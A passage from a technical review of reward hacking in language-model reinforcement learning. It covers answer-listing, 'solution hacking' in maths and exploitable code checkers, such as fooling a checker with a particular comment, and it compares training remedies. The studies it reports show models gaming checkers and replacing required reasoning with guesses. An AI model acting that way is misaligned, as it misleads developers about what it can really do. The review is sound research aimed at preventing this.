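The models often produced lists where they could not find the rule, and almost never did otherwise. In total, about 40 lists came from the two lower tiers and about 460 from the two upper ones. GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of all the lists, so the totals are weak evidence about models in general, but GPT-5 mini shows the same trend.

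Brevity doesn't explain the lists either. A list of ten trains is longer than a one-line rule, and GPT-5 mini wrote lists only when it reasoned for longer. It wrote none at low effort, using about 1,200 tokens per task, and 83 at high effort, using about 13,100.

Helff and colleagues found no such answers from models trained without verifiable rewards, and conclude that training with these rewards causes them. The comparison between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because Olmo-3 32B, which had this training, wrote no lists. Olmo-3.1, which had more of it, wrote a few.

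Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO on these tasks for about 500 updates, rewarding one with the ordinary checker and the other with the check on renamed tasks. In the first run, the scores from both checks rose together until about update 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the score on renamed tasks levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, but the two differed only in the reward.

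Even this run does not clearly meet the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. The score on renamed tasks stopped rising, but Helff and colleagues do not report that it fell below its starting value. Most people would still call the lists reward hacking, so requiring such a fall may be too strict for a general definition. The requirement works well for identifying cases where developers would have done better not to train the model.

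### Correct answers by the wrong method

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise with difficulty in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They use the term "solution hacking" for a correct answer in which the model replaces an essential step of the reasoning being tested with a guess, a search or a remembered formula. The same technique can be legitimate in one case and not in another. For example, a model can legitimately try possible roots of an equation if the method is accepted and it covers every possibility, but not recall one compound that fits the data without ruling out the alternatives.

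The researchers had three language models judge solutions by majority vote, with no model judging its own. The judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% to competition problems, and 37.4% to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, so they partly reflect models guessing when they are stuck. Among answers that counted as correct, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1% for the much weaker GPT-4.1.

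The judges were fairly unreliable. On 300 solutions that experts had labelled, they missed 39% of the hacked ones and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. Some of the labels are also debatable. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the numbers nearby and found the primes. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because it replaces the intended number-theory argument. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves the answer is right.

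They also told three of the models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to decline problems. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and clean fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from answers that the judges considered hacked.

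Ren and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on final answers causes models to take shortcuts, since guessing and checking always earns at least as much reward as giving up. They present this as a conjecture and did not train any models to test it. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini took fewer shortcuts than older ones, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the conjecture if the newer models also had more of this training.

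These two studies show that hard problems can also lead models to give answers without doing the intended reasoning. Both tested trained models on tasks of different difficulty, and the models were most prone to avoid that reasoning where it was most likely to fail. But neither study varied the difficulty of the training problems, so they do not rule out that easy training problems teach bad habits.

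### How readily models learn to exploit a checker

A faulty checker does not always produce hacking. *Investigating reward hacking* describes results from about 750 programming problems that the research group EleutherAI built with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. Some exploits were as simple as inserting a particular comment into the code. Each problem also had a secure checker for comparison.

The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many variations. Unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits, they learned them very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the exploitable and secure scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and much of that gap came from genuine but incorrect attempts that the weaker tests failed to catch.

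EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about a quarter of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Qwen could exploit the checkers about as well as GPT-OSS but tended to do so much less often, which may be why reinforcement learning had so little effect on the Qwen family.

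Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does occasionally. If an exploit appears in one rollout in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts contain it. If the model guesses blindly on a one-step Blocksworld puzzle, at least one guess is correct in about 90% of groups of that size. Rewarding lucky guesses on easy problems could therefore shape a model much sooner than an obscure flaw in a checker would, even though exploiting the flaw is a clearer case of reward hacking.

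### What depends on the name

The most useful practical question is whether the unwanted behaviour would still earn full reward on hard problems. Lists of trains would, so adding harder tasks to the training set would not discourage them. It might encourage them, since models resorted to lists most on the hardest tasks. A better checker fixed the problem.

Checking final answers more carefully wouldn't help with a model that answers every puzzle with one move, because the checker already rejects that answer to a two-step puzzle. The model needs different training problems instead. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the agent's habit of running past it. But a hard problem can correct a language model's habit only if the model sometimes solves the problem.

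Guessing falls between the two. Developers can make guesses fail more often by choosing problems with more possible answers, or they can keep the same problems and reward the reasoning as well as the result.

The line between a faulty reward and faulty training problems is not sharp. *AI Finds A Way* points out that the reward and the environment specify a task together. For example, training on 90% easy problems has the same average reward as training on an even mix in which each easy answer counts nine times as much as a hard one. A developer could blame the resulting preference for short answers on either the mix or the reward, and could correct it by changing either.

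For the claim about easy problems, though, the second kind of repair is more natural, and Parashar and colleagues chose it. Their method leaves the checker as it was and changes which problems the model sees, and when. Whatever they call the failure, that repair suits a habit that the model has wrongly extended to harder problems.

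## Which changes to training prevent it, and what do they cost?

Developers can try to keep training from rewarding short answers on easy problems, keep updates from making such answers more common, or keep the habit from spreading to hard problems. Most published tests of these remedies measure accuracy or training speed, and few measure whether a model stops answering hard problems too briefly.

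### Removing questions that a model can guess

The simplest way to stop guesses from earning reward is to drop the questions that invite them. The company Reflection collected over a million mathematics and science questions to train its model Beam, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains why it removed the guessable ones. A model that earns reward for guesses may learn to put a guess in its chain of thought instead of deriving the answer, and its reasoning then stops growing. Reflection removed:

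- yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and questions whose wording offers a short list of answers;
- questions with few possible answers, such as the rank of a matrix;
- questions whose answer is unusually common in the whole collection, such as 0, 1 or π;
- questions that a model can answer by reciting a definition or formula;
- questions that accidentally reveal or trivialize the answer.

Guessable questions can still be hard. For example, a model can guess the rank of a large matrix even when finding it would take a lot of work. Reflection had a separate filter for easy questions, which dropped those that the model could often solve with little reasoning before reinforcement learning. Its stated reason is that such questions waste computing time because they often produce no gradient.

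Other developers test directly whether a model can guess the answer. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) removes a problem if small models get it right on any of eight tries without thinking first, a rule it credits to the developers of the Kimi models. In 2025, the developers of Qwen3 similarly excluded questions that an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could answer correctly without a chain of thought, partly to prevent "superficial guessing" (*Qwen3 Technical Report*).

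The Qwen3 rule applied to the worked solutions that the model imitated before reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the developers chose 3,995 problems that were not used in the earlier stage, were learnable for the model, were as challenging as possible, and covered many subfields. Such challenging problems can seldom be solved with a quick answer, so these criteria may have had much the same effect as the rule.

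If the small models guess randomly and independently, the eight-try rule removes 99.6% of yes-or-no questions and 90% of questions with four options, but fewer than 1% of questions whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. It also removes problems that a small model can solve without guessing or writing out the steps. If the model solves such a problem in 20% of tries, the rule has an 83% chance of removing it.

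The rule would have removed some useful problems. The equations used by Ran-Milo and colleagues all had answers of 0 or 1, so it would have removed nearly all of them, including the easy ones from which two models learned to solve the hardest. It would also have removed most one-step Blocksworld puzzles, though Qwen 1.5B learned nothing from six-step puzzles alone. Reflection and the Qwen developers explain why they use their filters but give no scores from runs without them, so only their judgement supports the claim that the filters help.

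*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a filter that uses accuracy to exclude "trivial or degenerate" problems but does not target guessing. Its developers also added arithmetic problems with integers of 11 to 13 digits, whose answers a model could hardly guess.

Developers can also write new problems designed to discourage guessing. When Reflection used a model to generate university-level mathematics questions, the model had to solve each question and revise any for which it found a solution of one or two lines. This keeps the subject in the training set and requires only extra computing. Other remedies keep the problems and change what earns reward. For example, Xia and colleagues rewarded models for describing an image, and Helff and colleagues used a check on renamed tasks to counter lists of answers.

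### Discarding groups that teach nothing

*DAPO* (2025) introduced a widely used way of selecting problems during training, called dynamic sampling. It works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of problems and sample 16 responses to each.
2. Give each response 1 if its final answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong.
3. Discard every problem whose responses are all correct or all wrong, since all their advantages are zero.
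4. If fewer than 512 problems remain, draw more and repeat the first three steps.
5. Compute the advantages and update the model.

Without this filter, each batch contains fewer useful problems as the model masters more of them, and the updates become smaller and noisier. When the researchers added dynamic sampling to a Qwen2.5-32B run that already included four other changes, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain is between two and three problems.

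Dynamic sampling also discards the hardest problems. In GRPO this loses nothing directly, because a group of 16 failed attempts has no effect on the model. A discarded problem can return later, when the model may have improved enough to solve it. But the filter doesn't help the model find its first correct answer. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the filter keeps fewer than 2% of the groups for that problem.

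The filter leaves many easy problems in the batch. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, about 81% of the groups of answers to it still contain a failure, so the filter keeps them. If it solves the problem 99% of the time, the filter still keeps about 15%.

The filter also doesn't change how much easy problems count relative to hard ones in the average update. A discarded group would have added nothing, and replacing it with another randomly drawn group makes the average update larger without changing its direction. In the toy model of short and long answers, training therefore starts to favour short answers at the same share of easy problems as it would without the filter.

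Larger and steadier updates can still help a model learn from its few successes on hard problems. This may be one reason Parashar and colleagues got much better Blocksworld results with DAPO than with GRPO under the cosine schedule, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

Dynamic sampling rarely removes guessable questions, because it keeps any question whose group of sampled answers includes both right and wrong ones. If a model guesses blindly among four options, 99% of its groups of 16 answers are mixed in this way. A question that the model can only guess will therefore keep passing, so a training recipe may need both dynamic sampling and a filter that removes guessable questions.

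Some developers apply a similar rule only once, before training. *Act Wisely* (2026), which trains models to use tools on questions with images, keeps only problems with both successes and failures among eight rollouts. This saves computation during training but can permanently exclude a hard problem. A model that solves a problem 0.57% of the time, the average in Qu and colleagues' hard set, would have a 96% chance of failing all eight attempts. Yet their model learned to solve some problems of this kind. *TACO* (2026) avoids this loss by removing only problems the model solves on all eight rollouts.

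### Predicting which problems will be useful

The main drawback of dynamic sampling is that the model must answer many problems that the filter then discards. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training, because in some systems the longest responses determine how long sampling takes. But in *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that dynamic sampling used 2.4 to 4.6 times as many rollouts as random sampling across six runs. In the two runs with reported times, it took 2.4 and 3.3 times as long.

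Their alternative predicts which problems will give mixed results before the model answers them. It puts each problem in one of three states, depending on whether the model gets none, some or all of its eight responses right. From past results, it estimates how likely the problem is to move from one state to another between updates.

Suppose the method puts a 70% chance on a problem being partly solved now and 30% on it being unsolved. Suppose also that partly solved problems stay partly solved 60% of the time, and unsolved ones become partly solved 20% of the time. The chance that the problem will be partly solved at the next update is

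0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48.

The method trains on the problems with the highest such chance, then uses the results to update its estimates. It gives older results less weight because the model keeps changing. If the method has not chosen a problem for a while, its estimates for that problem drift back towards equal chances, so it may choose the problem again.

Mao and colleagues trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. They compared four ways of choosing problems, including history resampling, which permanently drops a problem once all eight responses to it are correct. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the number of rollouts and the training time in brackets.

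| Choice of problems | 1.5B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2 | 55.0 |
| Random | 48.6 (737,000; 27 h) | 59.3 (287,000; 30 h) |
| History resampling | 49.2 (737,000; 28 h) | 60.4 (287,000; 36 h) |
| Dynamic sampling | 52.0 (2,933,000; 89 h) | 62.4 (1,147,000; 73 h) |
| Predicted mixed results | 52.1 (737,000; 32 h) | 63.1 (287,000; 39 h) |

The predictive method matched dynamic sampling using a quarter of the rollouts and about half the time or less. It took somewhat longer than random sampling because the model's responses were longer. The predictions took a few thousandths of a second per update.

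Choosing partly solved problems also helped more on harder games in Countdown. Qwen2.5-3B trained on games with three or four numbers. On a similar mix, it reached 74.3% accuracy with this method and 69.9% with random sampling. On four-number games alone, it reached 47.8% and 39.4%, respectively.

Both the predictive method and dynamic sampling led to longer responses on MATH than random sampling did. However, Mao and colleagues measured length on the problems in each training batch, which became harder as training went on, and models usually write more on harder problems. The longer responses therefore may not mean that skipping mastered problems counteracts short answers. A fair test would compare responses to the same hard problems.

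The method also shares a weakness with dynamic sampling. It would often choose questions that the model can only answer by guessing, because it would correctly predict that they nearly always give mixed results.

### What is lost without easy problems

Removing easy problems can make answers too long. In the runs with the 7B model, history resampling made responses much longer late in training, often close to the limit of 8,192 tokens. Mao and colleagues attribute this to permanently removing too many relatively easy problems. The remaining problems were harder on average, and a model tends to write at great length when it cannot solve a problem.

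History resampling can permanently remove problems the model hasn't mastered. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time has a 17% chance of getting all eight responses right. Over five passes through the data, history resampling would have about a 60% chance of removing that problem, even if the model never got better at it.

Despite its longer responses, the 7B model still scored about one point higher than with random sampling. The longer responses appeared only in that setting, and the researchers did not test their explanation by putting the easy problems back. As with the other lengths, part of the increase would come from the harder set of problems. The result is a reason to be cautious about removing easy problems permanently, but it does not prove that a model needs them to keep its answers concise.

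In the runs of Qu and colleagues, the 1,000 easy problems that hindered learning on the hard set also raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 12 points. A developer who had removed them to protect learning on the hard set would have lost that gain. The problems also added variety, so they may not have raised accuracy because they were easy.

The choice between easy and hard problems also depends on what the developer wants to improve. Compared with GRPO, Yuan and colleagues' focus on hard problems raised pass@256 but slightly lowered pass@1. It is therefore better suited to a developer who can sample and check many answers than to one who needs the first answer to be right.

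Reflection's programming tasks ranged from trivial to national-olympiad level. Beam could reliably solve only about 10% of them at the start of training and about 70% by the end. Many problems in a set like this become easy as the model learns, so a developer who filters them only once can't control the mix of easy and hard problems later in training.

### Restricting the direction of the update

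Another approach keeps the problems and the reward the same but limits how training can change the model. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train a model briefly on clean worked examples. They then let reinforcement learning change the model's outputs only in the main directions in which the clean training changed them.

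A model's parameters are arranged in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. For each matrix, the researchers break down the change from clean training into separate directions, ordered by size, and keep the largest K. If G is the gradient that reinforcement learning would normally apply, they replace it with

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G.

The columns of U are the K directions. Λ is a diagonal matrix whose weights are proportional to the sizes of the directions and add up to one. If K is 2 and the first direction is three times as large as the second, the new update keeps 75% of the gradient's component in the first direction and 25% of its component in the second, and removes the rest.

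The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 math problems with a loophole in the prompt that let the model earn reward without solving the problem. They measured true reward on held-out problems without the loophole.

| Training | Highest true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Best comparison method | 0.525 | 0.440 | 0.000 |
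| One direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Under ordinary training, the model learned the loophole within about 50 updates and eventually lost all its real ability. In the restricted runs, it kept that ability for two epochs. With one direction, the model did not fully exploit the loophole within 400 updates, but with five or ten, it did so after about 200. The table covers only two epochs, probably about 190 updates given the stated batch settings, so it ends near the point where the weaker restrictions began to fail.

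Part of the benefit may come from smaller updates. The formula discards most of the gradient and scales down the rest, although some optimizers largely undo such scaling. An ordinary run with a lower learning rate would help show whether the direction of the updates matters or the model is just learning everything more slowly.

The method needs clean examples before reinforcement learning starts, so the developer must already know what good solutions look like. It also limits what the model can learn beyond those examples. Deng and colleagues say that using fewer directions gives more protection but leaves the model less freedom to adapt. They call the study preliminary.

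The experiments did not test the method on habits learned from easy problems, and they limited responses to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for long reasoning. The restriction might also fail to block a preference for short answers. If the clean examples include many short solutions to easy problems, one of the permitted directions could make answers shorter.

### The remedies compared

In the table, remedies labeled "reward" make guesses or shortcuts less likely to earn reward. Those labeled "update" change how reward alters the model, and those labeled "hard problems" help the model keep learning from hard problems.

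| Remedy | Link | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessability filters | Reward | Laboratories use them; no comparison runs | Can remove easy problems that teach useful steps |
| Reward for describing the image | Reward | MathVista: 64.6%, against 59.0% with plain GRPO | Longer output and extra grading |
| Checks on renamed tasks | Reward | Stopped one model from listing answers | Needs tasks with an equivalent version |
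| Corrected length normalization | Update | Stopped one model's collapse into short answers | A small change to the formula |
| Metis-1.6 fix | Update | Three short runs with mixed results | Weakens an intended reward for brevity |
| Directional projection | Update | Kept true reward above 0.5 for two epochs | Needs clean examples; may limit learning |
| Dynamic sampling | Hard problems | AIME 2024: 42% to 50% | 2.4 to 4.6 times as many rollouts |
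| Predicting mixed results | Hard problems | Matched dynamic sampling | Slightly longer training; may favour guessable questions |
| Gaussian schedule | Hard problems | Four-number Countdown: 70.4%, against 28.8% with balanced training; little effect on MATH | Needs tuning for each dataset |
| POPE | Hard problems | Hard-set pass@16: 42.5%, against 32.9% without prefixes | Needs human solutions |
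| SELF | Hard problems | Higher pass@256 than GRPO on Minerva for three models | Slightly lower pass@1 for one of them |
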